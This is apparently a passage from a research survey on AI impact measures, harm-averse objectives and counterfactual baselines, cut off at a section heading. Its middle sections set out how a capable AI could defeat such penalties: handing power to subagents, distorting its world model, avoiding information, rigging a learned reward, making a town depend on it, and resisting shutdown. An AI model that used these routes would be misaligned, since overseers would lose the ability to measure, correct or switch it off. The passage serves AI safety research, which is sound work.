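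The harm-averse AI compares each plan with leaving the investment alone in the same market. The extra $10 makes Alice better off in every case, so it causes no harm, and the AI chooses it when the harm penalty λ is above about 12. Below that, the AI multiplies the investment by 20, so using the right alternative doesn't protect Alice if the penalty is too weak.

Richens and colleagues also calculated doses of the drug aripiprazole, using a model fitted to earlier trials and a default dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and the best dose with λ = 100 was 17.3 mg. They found that a lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect. In the model, part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms is assumed to be the same with and without the drug, so it cancels out. Trials that give each patient a single dose can't confirm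 that assumption.

### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

A factual objective depends only on the action, the context and the outcome. Standard machine-learning objectives, including rewards learned from human feedback, are factual. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another available action does at least as much good on average and causes less expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, the environment could change in a way that makes maximising the objective lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the AI is retrained after the change.

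The theorem requires a default and at least two other actions. It also requires the outcome to matter enough that the best result of each action is better than the worst result of any other. This rules out, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated.

The proof uses environments that produce the same data. Suppose treatments A and B both save 80% of patients, and B harms 10%. In the first environment, A harms nobody. In the second, A harms 20%, but the survival rates are the same. Under a factual objective, neither treatment's score changes between environments. If A scores higher, the AI chooses the more harmful treatment in the second environment. If B scores higher, it does so in the first. If the scores are equal, the objective allows either mistake.

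Human reviewers could teach the AI to avoid a treatment by giving a lower score to deaths that follow it. This works while that treatment remains the more harmful one. If the treatments' hidden effects change, the old scores may lead the AI to choose the more harmful treatment.

The theorem shows that a harmful change is possible, but not that it is likely or that the harm would be large. The comparison also somewhat favors the harm-averse AI, because the proof that it never acts in a strictly harmful way assumes that it knows the true causal model. The two environments above produce identical data on actions and outcomes, so an AI that learns only from this data can't tell how much harm to subtract. A counterfactual objective therefore requires causal knowledge from another source.

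### Pre-emption and omission

Counterfactual harm is based on a common philosophical account, in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The philosopher Ben Bradley considered the objections to this account so serious that he proposed replacing the notion of harm, which he called a "Frankensteinian jumble". Two of these objections also apply to impact measures.

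Pre-emption occurs when one event brings about a result that another event would have caused anyway. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone that can't tell a refugee camp from the camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. It bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died in the rebel attack anyway, so the bombing counts as harmless when compared with inaction. Likewise, an AI with an inaction baseline could smash a vase that was about to fall and break, and receive no penalty.

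Beckers and colleagues define harm differently. An action harms a person if the outcome is worse than a default level of well-being and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they change the action while holding chosen other facts as they actually were. The rebels did not kill the refugees, because the drone had already done so. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill them, the refugees survive when the drone doesn't bomb them, so the bombing counts as harming them.

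Richens and colleagues instead limit the comparison to certain causal paths. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The comparison leaves out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, so in the alternative where Alice doesn't steal the clubs, Eve doesn't either. Bob keeps his clubs in that alternative, so Alice's theft harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues object that nothing in this method determines which paths to include, so a modeller can choose the ones that give the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply that different questions need different paths. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before a better thief would have taken $2. In another, she shoots Bob painlessly just before Eve would have tortured him to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but the theft seems to harm Bob and the shooting arguably does not.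 Alice shot him because of the effect on Eve, so the comparison should include that effect.

Beckers and colleagues deal with such cases by distinguishing harm from strict harm, which excludes actions that prevented something worse. For example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car within eight seconds, and Bob, the self-driving car's driver, has ten seconds to react to an alert. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. If the only other option was the collision, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob argues that he could have avoided both the collision and the fence if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. The dispute is about which alternatives to consider, and the definition doesn't settle it.

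The problem of omission is that failing to help can look like harm. If Alice decides to keep her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, he is worse off than if she had given them to him, but most people would say that she only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues treat keeping the clubs as the default action, so Alice causes no harm. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him.

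Beckers and colleagues get similar results by changing the default level of well-being. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in a country where tipping isn't customary. Neither group gives a general rule for choosing the default, so both replies depend on a judgement about what people are entitled to expect. Choosing an inaction baseline settles that judgement in advance, since doing nothing can then never count as harm.

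### Where the two definitions disagree

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues turn their definition into a number. The harm compared with one alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where u(o) is the value of the actual outcome, u(o′) is the value of the alternative outcome and d is the default level. The total harm is the largest such number over all the alternatives that pass the causation test.

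With recovery as the default level, they find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients instead of 0%, and Treatment 2 harms 20% instead of 10%. All the deaths after Treatment 2 count as harm because the treatment killed those patients before the disease could. Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die of the disease, and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, or 16% of all patients.

Richens and colleagues object that this compares every patient with the best treatment for that patient. Medical researchers usually compare a treatment with a placebo, and they would call Treatment 1 less effective for some patients, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues reply that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so doing nothing would be preferable to Treatment 2. That follows if the doctor only minimises harm, but an AI that also values survival would leave patients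 untreated only if λ were above 3. If the default level is instead recovery, leaving everyone untreated harms 46% of patients, because at least one of the treatments would have saved nearly all of the 50% who die.

Richens and colleagues also present a case in which the rival definition finds harm where there seems to be none. A soldier is drowning, and an officer decides not to rescue him. One sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if that fact stays fixed, a rescue would have saved the soldier. The officer's decision therefore counts as harmful. This is a serious problem for an AI's objective, because the AI could be penalized for deaths it had no way to prevent.

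The rival definition is also harder to compute, because it requires searching through both alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect the relevant causal models to be small enough for this, but Richens and colleagues point out that even their drug-dose model allows a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

### Whether to penalise harm separately

The causal researchers Mueller and Pearl argue that doctors should consider the probabilities of benefit and harm separately. Beckers and colleagues summarise the pair's apparent rule as treating a patient only if the probability of benefit is more than (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. When λ is zero, this is the standard rule of treating whenever treatment raises the average chance of survival. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) reject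 any use of counterfactuals in treatment decisions. They call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and defend the standard rule.

Sarvet and Stensrud argue in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that supporters and opponents of counterfactuals would make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The debate has continued, for instance in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026).

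Sarvet and Stensrud point out in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that when the two approaches disagree and the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the counterfactual rule, which penalizes harm. Suppose a third treatment saves 84% of patients but kills 10% who would have recovered untreated. With λ = 1, it scores 0.74 and Treatment 1 scores 0.80, so the AI chooses Treatment 1, and four more patients in every hundred die than would have under the third treatment. A designer who sets λ above zero has to accept such extra deaths in exchange for an AI that is less likely to kill people who would otherwise have lived.

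## Can the AI manipulate the alternative or the comparison?

A mistake about the alternative can make a harmful plan look harmless. An AI might also cause this deliberately, because a lower penalty raises its score even if the world is no better off. This concern rests mainly on arguments about what a capable AI would gain from such behaviour, which don't establish how often real systems do this.

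### Making people depend on the AI

Suppose a town's staff pump 100 units of water a day. An AI takes over the pumps, and within a few years the staff have retired or found other work. If the AI stopped now, the taps would run dry. Stopping would also be dangerous for the driver on a winding road, but here the AI's own work created the danger.

The AI now considers diverting 40 units a day to a factory. The table gives the deviation for one day. The first number in each cell counts only losses, and the second counts all change.

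| Default | Water under the default | Stop | Supply the town fully | Divert 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 60 |
| Inaction | 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 40 / 40 |
| Starting state | 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 40 / 40 |
| A trained operator runs the pumps | 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 40 / 40 |

With the stepwise baseline, a measure that counts only losses gives the diversion no penalty, because 60 units are better than none. A measure that counts all change even penalizes a full supply more than the diversion. The inaction baseline has the same weakness if it restarts when a reward arrives after the staff have left.

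Long rollouts can penalize the AI for making the town depend on it. When the AI takes over the pumps, it simulates doing nothing afterwards and predicts that the town will run out of water. But the penalty applies only once, and an AI that expects to divert water for twenty years may still gain more than it loses.

With the inaction and starting-state baselines, the comparison is still with a town that has a working supply, so dependence doesn't hide the diversion. But stopping now has a deviation of 100 a day, which gives the AI a reason to resist being switched off. A safer default might be an orderly handover to trained staff. The town would have to keep training them, or the handover would be possible only in the AI's forecasts.

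An AI can also influence the stepwise comparison by limiting its own options. Suppose a measure adds up changes in the AI's ability to achieve an auxiliary goal, and that ability starts at 10 points. Ten planned steps would each change it by 3 points, for a total of 30. If the AI first makes the goal permanently unattainable for itself, the total is only 10, because the later steps can't change its ability any further. A gridworld example has shown this kind of incentive under attainable utility preservation (AUP).

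### Responses to a failed start

In Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative, the start signal fails, and the AI's makers would probably then try again or start a different AI. If the replacement would reason in the same way and take over, a takeover by the first AI leads to the same catastrophe as the alternative, so R is close to zero. Waiting three months before the second attempt may not help, because the first AI could choose a plan whose effects appear only after the replacement would have started.

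The makers could instead plan to use another kind of AI. If that AI is safe, they would have little need for the low-impact one, and if it isn't, the alternative again includes a catastrophe. This dilemma is somewhat overstated, because they could also wait or use a slower, safe method.

Armstrong's essay *humans get different counterfactuals* proposes sending the start signal through two stages. The first blocks it 1% of the time, and the second blocks it, say, one time in a million. The AI's alternative is the case where the second stage blocks the signal, but people can't tell which stage blocked it. After a failed start, they would be about 99.99% sure that the ordinary 1% failure had occurred, so they would have no reason to doubt their whole understanding of the world. A 1% failure is also likely enough that people could plan for it, for example by committing in advance not to try again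 immediately.

In return, the makers accept that the AI fails to start about once in a hundred attempts. They also have to be willing to keep their commitment, because if the AI predicts they would break it, the alternative again includes a second attempt. The essay rules out the method when a failed start would itself be extremely dangerous.

*Acausal trade barriers* deals with AIs that coordinate without any contact. Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. Each can make either ten of the other's items or one of its own. They reason identically, so each expects the other to choose as it does, and both make ten items for the other. The essay replaces Clippy's score p, the number of paperclips, with

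p′ = p − E(p | off)

where E(p | off) is the number of paperclips expected if Clippy had never started. Stapley can't see whether Clippy exists, so a cooperative Stapley would make ten paperclips anyway. Clippy now scores 10 − 10 = 0 for cooperating and 1 − 0 = 1 for making its own paperclip, so cooperation ends. Unlike a fixed alternative, the subtracted term doesn't cancel out when Clippy compares its options, because it changes with Clippy's choice.

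Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting this method to failed starts, but they don't work out the details. Subtracting the expected task score would remove the AI's gain from a takeover that its replacement would also have carried out. But R would still be near zero, so the AI would lose a motive for the takeover without being penalized for it. The method also fails if Stapley can check whether Clippy exists. Stapley could then make paperclips only if Clippy exists, and cooperation would earn Clippy the full 10 points again.

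A third approach makes the AI ignore the second attempt. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show how to make an AI act as if some event Z could never happen. The AI receives its usual reward if Z doesn't occur and a fixed reward c if it does:

R′ = c · I + (1 − I) · R

Here R is the usual reward, not the impact measure, and I is 1 if Z occurs and 0 otherwise. Nothing the AI does can change its reward when Z occurs, so it plans only for cases where Z doesn't occur. If Z were "the coin lands heads", the AI would accept a bet that wins a penny on tails and loses a fortune on heads. The method works only if the AI can't affect the probability of Z.

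For a failed start, Z would be "someone tries again". The AI would then compare itself with worlds where nobody does. If a second attempt is almost certain, those worlds may be strange, such as ones where the company has gone bankrupt. The two-stage signal could reduce this problem by making it more normal for people not to try again.

Several AIs can also do harm together without any failed start. Suppose 1,000 irrigation AIs each take 0.1% of a lake's water. Each compares the lake with how it would be if only that AI were off, and finds a deviation of 0.1%, although together they empty the lake. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They call this a patch, and warn that people stop patching when they can't think of more failures, even though some may remain.

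### Standards the AI can't influence

The AI may also be able to change the standard by which it is judged. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a reward written on paper in an envelope. If the AI has to maximise the reward that someone wrote an hour ago, it can only find out what was written. If it has to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If it has to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody turned it on, it can still write a message, but it learns nothing from that message about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

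A standard is uninfluenceable if it depends only on facts about the environment, which the AI can learn but not change. It is riggable if the AI's choices affect what it expects the standard to be on average. Preventing rigging is not always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the AI can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the AI hasn't rigged the standard, but it now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

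Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a gridworld where an agent could collect money, worth 10 points if its correct career was banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if it was medicine. It lost 0.1 points per step. The ordinary agent adopted the career named by whichever parent it asked first, and gave each career a 50% chance if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent used the answer its mother would have given if it had gone straight to her. The table shows both agents' scores by the counterfactual agent's standard.

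| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asked the mother a question whose answer it already knew, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | avoided asking and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asked the father, who was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

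When the parents always agreed but the agents didn't know their answer, both agents scored 5.2. The experiment shows that simple learning agents can acquire the predicted incentives, including a reason to avoid information. The counterfactual agent's higher scores are less informative, because the experiment defined that agent's standard as the correct one. The world also had only 36 possible combinations of position and belief.

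Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar problem at a concert. A robot gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, then earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. A human checks 1% of guests, corrects any mistakes and deducts a point for each. The robot earns about 0.50 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody.

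Their first remedy replaces "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot had always checked ID". The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The remedy requires a default policy that produces a sensible standard, even if following that policy would score badly, as it would here. It also means people can't change the standard by giving someone a wristband or taking one away.

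To give people actual control, a second remedy counts the drinks reward only for guests whom the human checks. The robot then has to treat every guest as one who might be checked. This works only if it can neither predict nor influence whom the human checks.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider an AI whose goal people may later change. A corrective payment makes up for the reward the AI expects to lose, so the AI has no reason to resist the change or prepare for the new goal. But deleting the payment rule would not change the AI's expected reward, so it has no reason to preserve the rule.

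All these remedies give up some usefulness or control to make the AI indifferent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a designer can always make an AI indifferent to chosen parts of the world by editing the model it plans with. In the extreme case, the designer removes every goal from the model, and the AI's behaviour is then unrelated to its task. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can change the objective the AI is learning while it runs, the AI can almost certainly rig the learning process. To prevent this, people must settle much more in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

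### Giving the power to a subagent

A measure based on the AI's own abilities may miss power held by a subagent, which is a system the AI creates to act on its behalf. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 10 points to the paperclip AI if it does nothing. If it takes over the neighbouring workshops, it could earn 100 points for that goal, so AUP gives the takeover a deviation of 9. Now suppose the AI instead builds a subagent that takes over the workshops and makes paperclips, but is built not to help with the auxiliary goal. The goal is still worth 10 points to the original AI, so the measured deviation is zero.

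Armstrong develops this argument in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. *Subagents and impact measures*, a companion essay, states that subagents can let an AI become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. The AI can satisfy a limit on gains by giving an ability to a subagent instead of acquiring it, but it can satisfy a limit on losses only by keeping the ability itself. For example, if the takeover reduced the auxiliary goal's value to the AI from 10 to 4, the deviation would be 0.6 whether the AI or its subagent carried it out.

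The argument therefore weakens the protection against a takeover more than the protection against lost options.

Naiff and Goel list two conditions for the strategy to work. The AI must not control the subagent once it starts acting, or the subagent's actions would count as the AI's own. Creating the subagent must also not incur a large penalty. They consider these conditions fairly easy to meet, and note that the AI could persuade a human to act for it instead of creating a subagent.

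*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that under the stepwise baseline, an AI can defeat every impact measure by building a subagent, including the measure based on twenty billion questions about the world. Once the subagent is running, the original AI can choose to do nothing. This matches its default action, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. Rollouts could still penalise the AI for building the subagent, if they extend far enough and predict what the subagent will do.

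| Measure | Effect of a subagent, inaction baseline | Effect of a subagent, stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | penalty still works | penalty fails |
| Relative reachability, losses only | penalty still works | penalty fails |
| AUP, all change | penalty mostly fails | penalty fails |

Under the inaction baseline, the alternative contains neither the AI nor its subagent, so a measure of the world counts whatever the subagent changes. This is the clearest remedy, but it brings back the incentive to undo wanted effects. The designer could also count a subagent's abilities toward the AI's total, but would then need a definition of "subagent" that covers a human the AI has persuaded without covering everyone it has ever helped.

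### Distorting the world model

The AI calculates R with its own world model, so it may be able to lower R by changing the model. Suppose the AI's model correctly predicts that draining a lake would kill 30 tonnes of fish. The AI considers altering the model to predict no deaths and then draining the lake. The plan's predicted deviation, R, is still 30 if the AI calculates it with the model it has when it makes the plan, but zero if it uses the altered model.

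Armstrong and Levinstein consider the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too. They aren't fully reassured, because a programming mistake could be disastrous. For example, a designer might define the model as the output of a particular box, which the AI could physically modify. Another might protect the model but not the software that prepares its inputs. They also argue that a penalty calculated by the AI isn't an ordinary utility function, which scores outcomes themselves, and that an AI will try to change any goal that isn't one if it can.

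Naiff and Goel think an AI has an even stronger incentive to distort a world model than to tamper with a reward signal. Distorting the model removes an obstacle to the AI's actual task, such as getting the lake's water to the farms, whereas tampering with the signal only gives it a high reward.

An AI might be able to manipulate the comparison by avoiding information, without altering the model directly. The gridworld agent kept a favourable standard by not asking its parents, and an AI that chooses its own observations could similarly avoid counting the fish. Periodic checks by people would make this harder, provided the AI can't choose what they inspect.

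Naiff and Goel propose an impact classifier trained separately from the world model. This could also help, but only if the AI can't alter the classifier or the world model. Even then, they warn, an AI might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and they call for studies of how often this happens.

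## How can an AI held close to an alternative still do useful work?

Under most impact measures, an AI that never acts has zero deviation, but it also does no work. To get useful work from an AI, the designer has to weaken the penalty for deviating or exempt the intended effect, without also allowing dangerous plans.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The range of μ in which the paperclip AI runs as usual follows from the outputs and deviations of its three plans: (0, 0) for standing idle, (10, 2) for running as usual and (100, 80) for the takeover. Running as usual beats standing idle when

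10 − 2μ > 0, so μ < 5

and beats the takeover when

10 − 2μ > 100 − 80μ, so μ > 90/78 ≈ 1.15

The 78 is the difference between the two deviations. If the measure gives the takeover a lower deviation, this difference shrinks and the safe range narrows.

| Deviation of the takeover | Values of μ for which the AI runs as usual |
|---|---|
| 80 | 1.15 to 5 |
| 50 | 1.88 to 5 |
| 30 | 3.21 to 5 |
| 22 | 4.5 to 5 |
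| 20 or less | none |

At a deviation of 20, the takeover makes five boxes per unit of deviation, the same as running as usual. If the takeover's deviation is 20 or less, the AI stands idle while μ is high and switches directly to the takeover once μ is low enough. A moderate plan can score highest only if it produces more per unit of deviation than the dangerous plans do. Capping the task score makes this easier.

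Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where no value of μ works. The AI earns rewards for production and a penalty, scaled by μ, for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions make the same amount of product, but one releases 10 tonnes of toxic waste and the other 12 tonnes of oxygen. The toxic reaction scores higher for every μ above zero. Raising μ eventually makes the AI shut the plant down, but getting it to choose the harmless reaction requires a better deviation measure.

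The weight μ also converts units, so if the designer records the waste in kilograms instead of tonnes, μ must be a thousand times smaller to have the same effect. A designer therefore can't infer much about the right value for one measure from a value that worked with another.

### Lowering the weight until the AI acts

A designer could start with a very high μ, so that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million steps could have no effect and the next one could skip the safe range.

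In the paperclip example, suppose the designer starts μ at 1,000 and subtracts 10 each time. The AI is still idle after 99 cuts, when μ is 10. The next cut brings μ to zero, and the AI takes over the neighbouring workshops.

Halving μ works better here. The eighth halving brings it from 7.8 to 3.9, which is inside the safe range. Halving from any starting point above this range will land inside it, because the top is more than four times the bottom. But if the takeover's deviation were 30, the top would be only about 1.6 times the bottom, and a designer who started at 800 would skip the range by going from 6.25 to about 3.1.

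The designer can estimate the range without knowing every possible plan, using the output and deviation of one acceptable plan, the highest output among dangerous plans, and the lowest deviation among them. With a cap of 12 boxes on the task score, the paperclip range runs from about 0.03 to 5, which makes it much easier to choose a value inside it. However, the lowest deviation among dangerous plans is hard to estimate because it depends on plans the designer may not have imagined.

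A hard limit on deviation avoids some of these problems. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight can substitute for such a limit, but the two don't always allow the same plans. If the takeover's deviation were 15, a limit of 10 would make the AI run as usual, but no penalty weight μ would. However, a limit gives the AI no reason to deviate less than the limit allows. If another plan made 10.1 boxes with a deviation of 9.9, the AI would choose it for the extra tenth of a box, whereas with μ = 2 it would not.

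A deeper problem, according to Armstrong and Levinstein, is that any useful work might have a large impact. If people know that the AI has done something, they may report and discuss it, which could influence economic policy, philosophy and future AI development. Suppose the publicity adds 10 to the deviation of every plan except standing idle. Running as usual then makes 0.83 boxes per unit of deviation and the takeover makes 1.11, so the safe range disappears.

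### Leaving a message out of the comparison

The designer usually knows what the AI is supposed to achieve, so Armstrong and Levinstein propose ways to exempt the intended effect from the penalty.

In the simplest version, the AI's only intended output is a message, O. If the AI is off, another system sends a random message instead, so any message has some chance of appearing without the AI. The penalty then compares worlds that contain the same message:

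R = max |P(V | on, O) − P(V | off, O)|

As before, V is a list of values for many features of the world. Suppose O is a recipe for a new drug. The penalty compares V in the actual world with V in a world where the random system happened to produce the same recipe. People would make and sell the drug in both worlds, so the penalty doesn't count these effects. If the AI also broke into the drug company's computers, the penalty would count that, because it would happen only in the actual world.

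This method blocks other routes to influence but leaves the content of the message unrestricted. The recipe could be for a poison, or the message could persuade its reader to release the AI, so Armstrong and Levinstein call this an "unsafe output channel."

The alternative is also extremely unlikely, because a random system that picks each character from 26 letters and a space has about one chance in 10¹⁴³ of producing a particular 100-character message. If such a message appeared while the AI was off, tampering would be a far more likely explanation than chance. The AI might then compare the actual world with one that contains a saboteur, much as it might infer a power cut from a failed start signal.

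### Rewarding success that could have been luck

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider replacing the random system with a source of sensible messages, such as a person or a chatbot. A coherent message would no longer show that the AI was on. But the AI would minimise its impact by imitating the person or chatbot perfectly, so the designer would gain nothing from the AI.

One solution is to compare worlds with the same result instead of the same message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random system picks one if the AI is off. A year later, the AI's makers announce "the AI's advice was good" if the chosen stock did better than all the others. The penalty then measures the difference between the world where the AI was on and this announcement was made, and a world where the AI was off and the random pick turned out to be the best.

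If the AI chooses the stock through good forecasting, the two worlds look alike. If it sabotages the other 999 companies so that its stock wins, the worlds look very different and the penalty is high. The AI can therefore raise the chance of success well above one in a thousand, but only in a way that leaves the world looking as it would after a lucky guess. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump".

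Making the announcement the AI's only target would be dangerous, because the AI could fake it. Here, a fake announcement would count as a deviation from the alternative, since lucky guesses lead to honest announcements.

However, the penalty covers only the cases where the makers announce success. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of crashing the stock market, and the makers announce nothing if the market crashes. The crash then adds nothing to the penalty, and the AI treats it like any other failed recommendation. The result must also be something that could plausibly happen without the AI. A random choice can easily pick the best of a thousand stocks, but it is very unlikely to produce a cure for cancer.

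### Two AIs and an asteroid

Some tasks require a result that would almost never happen by luck. In another of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI wouldn't help aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous change from the alternative.

One proposal uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's task is to give a laser's correct x-coordinate, and Bob's is to give the y-coordinate. Each AI's objective counts only cases where the other is off, even if the other is almost certainly on.

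| | Bob is off | Bob is on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is off | asteroid hits | asteroid hits |
| Alice is on | asteroid hits | asteroid misses |

Alice considers only the case where Bob is off. In that case, the asteroid hits whether or not she gives her coordinate, so giving it has almost no impact. Bob reasons the same way about the case where Alice is off. Both therefore give the correct coordinates, and the laser deflects the asteroid. Alice still has a reason not to escape or take over the world, because those actions would have a large impact even if Bob were off.

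The penalty does not cover harm that happens only when both AIs are on, so Alice has no incentive to avoid it, though she has no particular reason to cause it. She can do little damage with a single coordinate, so this gap matters more for tasks with complex outputs.

The method also fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Alice would have to act as if Bob were off while watching him move, so Armstrong and Levinstein expect her behaviour to become unpredictable.

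Armstrong and Levinstein considered extending the method by having two AIs, Alice and Bob, each learn general rules such as "don't take over the world" from cases where the other is off. A subagent would then follow them in the real world. But the rule "if Bob is off, do nothing; if Bob is on, start a nuclear war" also has a low impact in every case Alice considers, because Bob is off in all of them. People can see that this rule is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to make an AI exclude such rules.

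### Neutral, safe and useful

These methods all require the designer to describe the wanted effect. Some researchers doubt that a general impact measure could allow useful work without much more information about human values. Turner invited such doubts in an online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019).

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks it is hard to design an impact measure that is independent of human values, prevents every catastrophe and still lets the AI do useful things. In his view, most proposals are meant to achieve the first two goals but include little about usefulness.

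A penalty can easily be both neutral and safe if the AI doesn't have to be useful. If the task score can't exceed 1, a penalty of 2 for every action except the no-op guarantees that the AI never acts. Keeping the AI useful is harder because the same event can be harmless or terrible depending on what people value. If people cared above all about never losing to a machine at Go, a program that beat the human champion would be a catastrophe. A neutral penalty strict enough to prevent this would also rule out the program in the real world, where it does no such harm.

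A measure based on people's abilities might distinguish real catastrophes from losing at Go without knowing exactly what people value, because real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve almost any goal, while losing at Go does not. This works well for extinction or a takeover, but less well for an event that people want never to happen even once, such as extreme suffering inside a computer simulation, because it might not affect anyone's abilities.

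Daniel Filan argues in the discussion that an impact measure can ignore the countless trivial effects of running a computer program only if it describes the world much as people do when they judge it. He suspects that teaching an AI this description would take as much human input as teaching it human values, which would make the impact measure unnecessary. But he calls this an impression and can't rule out that a good measure exists.

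Krakovna sets a lower standard, that a measure only has to be easier to specify than human values. She thinks an existing method, which Shah helped to develop, may already meet it. The method infers people's preferences from the state of the world when the AI starts, without direct human input. If a vase is still whole in a busy room, people have probably been careful not to break it. This is a good reply to the demand for neutrality, but the method relies on people having already shaped the surroundings. The state of a room contains less information about what they would think of a new technology.

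Krakovna worries that if the penalty ignores unpredictable effects, an AI might cause them deliberately. Limiting the AI's ability to predict would prevent this but also make it less useful. If researchers can't solve such problems, she expects the penalty to restrict harmless actions along with harmful ones, forcing a steep trade-off between safety and capability.

### When good and bad outcomes are equally large

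The dispute so far rests on the assumption that the feared outcome has a much larger impact than the wanted one. This may be false for some of the most valuable work, such as improving institutions or helping governments negotiate agreements, because success would also change the world a great deal.

A bad outcome could be just as large and develop gradually. AI systems might speed up events until people can no longer follow them, and people might hand over one decision after another because they can't keep up otherwise. If both outcomes have a deviation of 80 from a world without AI, no penalty weight can allow one and prevent the other. As at the chemical plant, the measure is missing information, but here that information is about the whole direction of society.

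Low-impact AI fits better in a world where people have agreed not to transform society quickly and mainly fear doing so by accident. Limits on each AI could also slow the overall pace of change. But many small impacts can add up, as with the irrigation AIs that together emptied a lake, and a developer could get ahead of competitors by weakening or removing the penalty.

### What the penalty is for

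How serious these objections are depends on what the designer wants the penalty to do.

| Purpose | What the penalty has to do | Main objections that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Complete safeguard for any task | prevent every catastrophe and allow useful work | all of the above |
| Limit on an AI with one narrow task | stop the AI gaining power beyond what the task needs | it may allow smaller harms, and competitors may do without it |
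| Margin for error around learned values | hold back extreme plans until the AI knows more | the learned values must already be roughly right |
| Temporary protection during testing | prevent disasters while developers study the AI | good behaviour may depend on the penalty |
| Signal to consult a person | identify plans that need approval | frequent false alarms, and plans that people can't judge |

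Wei Dai, another participant in the 2019 discussion, distinguishes AI that is safe for general use from AI that is only safe enough for reducing the risk of human extinction. A measure that prevents only catastrophes might still allow the AI to cause serious damage while it designs a better widget. Such damage could be acceptable if the AI's work lowers the risk of extinction, but not if it only improves ordinary products. Designers would then have to restrict what people use the AI for.

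A penalty used as a margin for error doesn't need to be neutral, because the AI is already learning what people value. A household AI could start with laundry and dishes under a high μ, then take on larger tasks as it gathers evidence and μ falls. This resembles Kosoy's scheme, in which the AI moves away from a safe policy as it learns.

Usefulness matters least during testing, when nobody depends on the AI's work. The designer can set μ too high without losing much, as long as the AI does enough to be worth studying. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing each version in environments increasingly like the one where people will use it. A trading AI, for example, could first run on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. If the developers later remove the penalty, they have to repeat these tests, because the penalty may have been the only reason the AI avoided a dangerous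 plan.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest that a high deviation could prompt the AI to ask for feedback instead of lowering its score. The paperclip AI could run as usual but would need approval for any plan with a deviation above 10. It would then have to ask about the takeover, however many boxes the plan would make. At the chemical plant, a person could see that one kind of waste was toxic and the other harmless, even though the measure rated them almost equally. The method still depends on people understanding the plans they approve, which becomes harder if AI is already changing the world faster than they can follow.

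## What happened when relative objectives were tried in learned systems?

Outside small gridworlds, an AI cannot perfectly predict what would happen if it did nothing, so the comparison has to rely on another source, such as experience, a simulator or the outputs of other models. Several researchers have tested relative objectives by building systems in which the AI chooses its actions using the comparison. Other studies only count side effects after the AI has acted, which shows how common the problem is but not whether a relative objective would reduce it.

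### One learned goal in SafeLife

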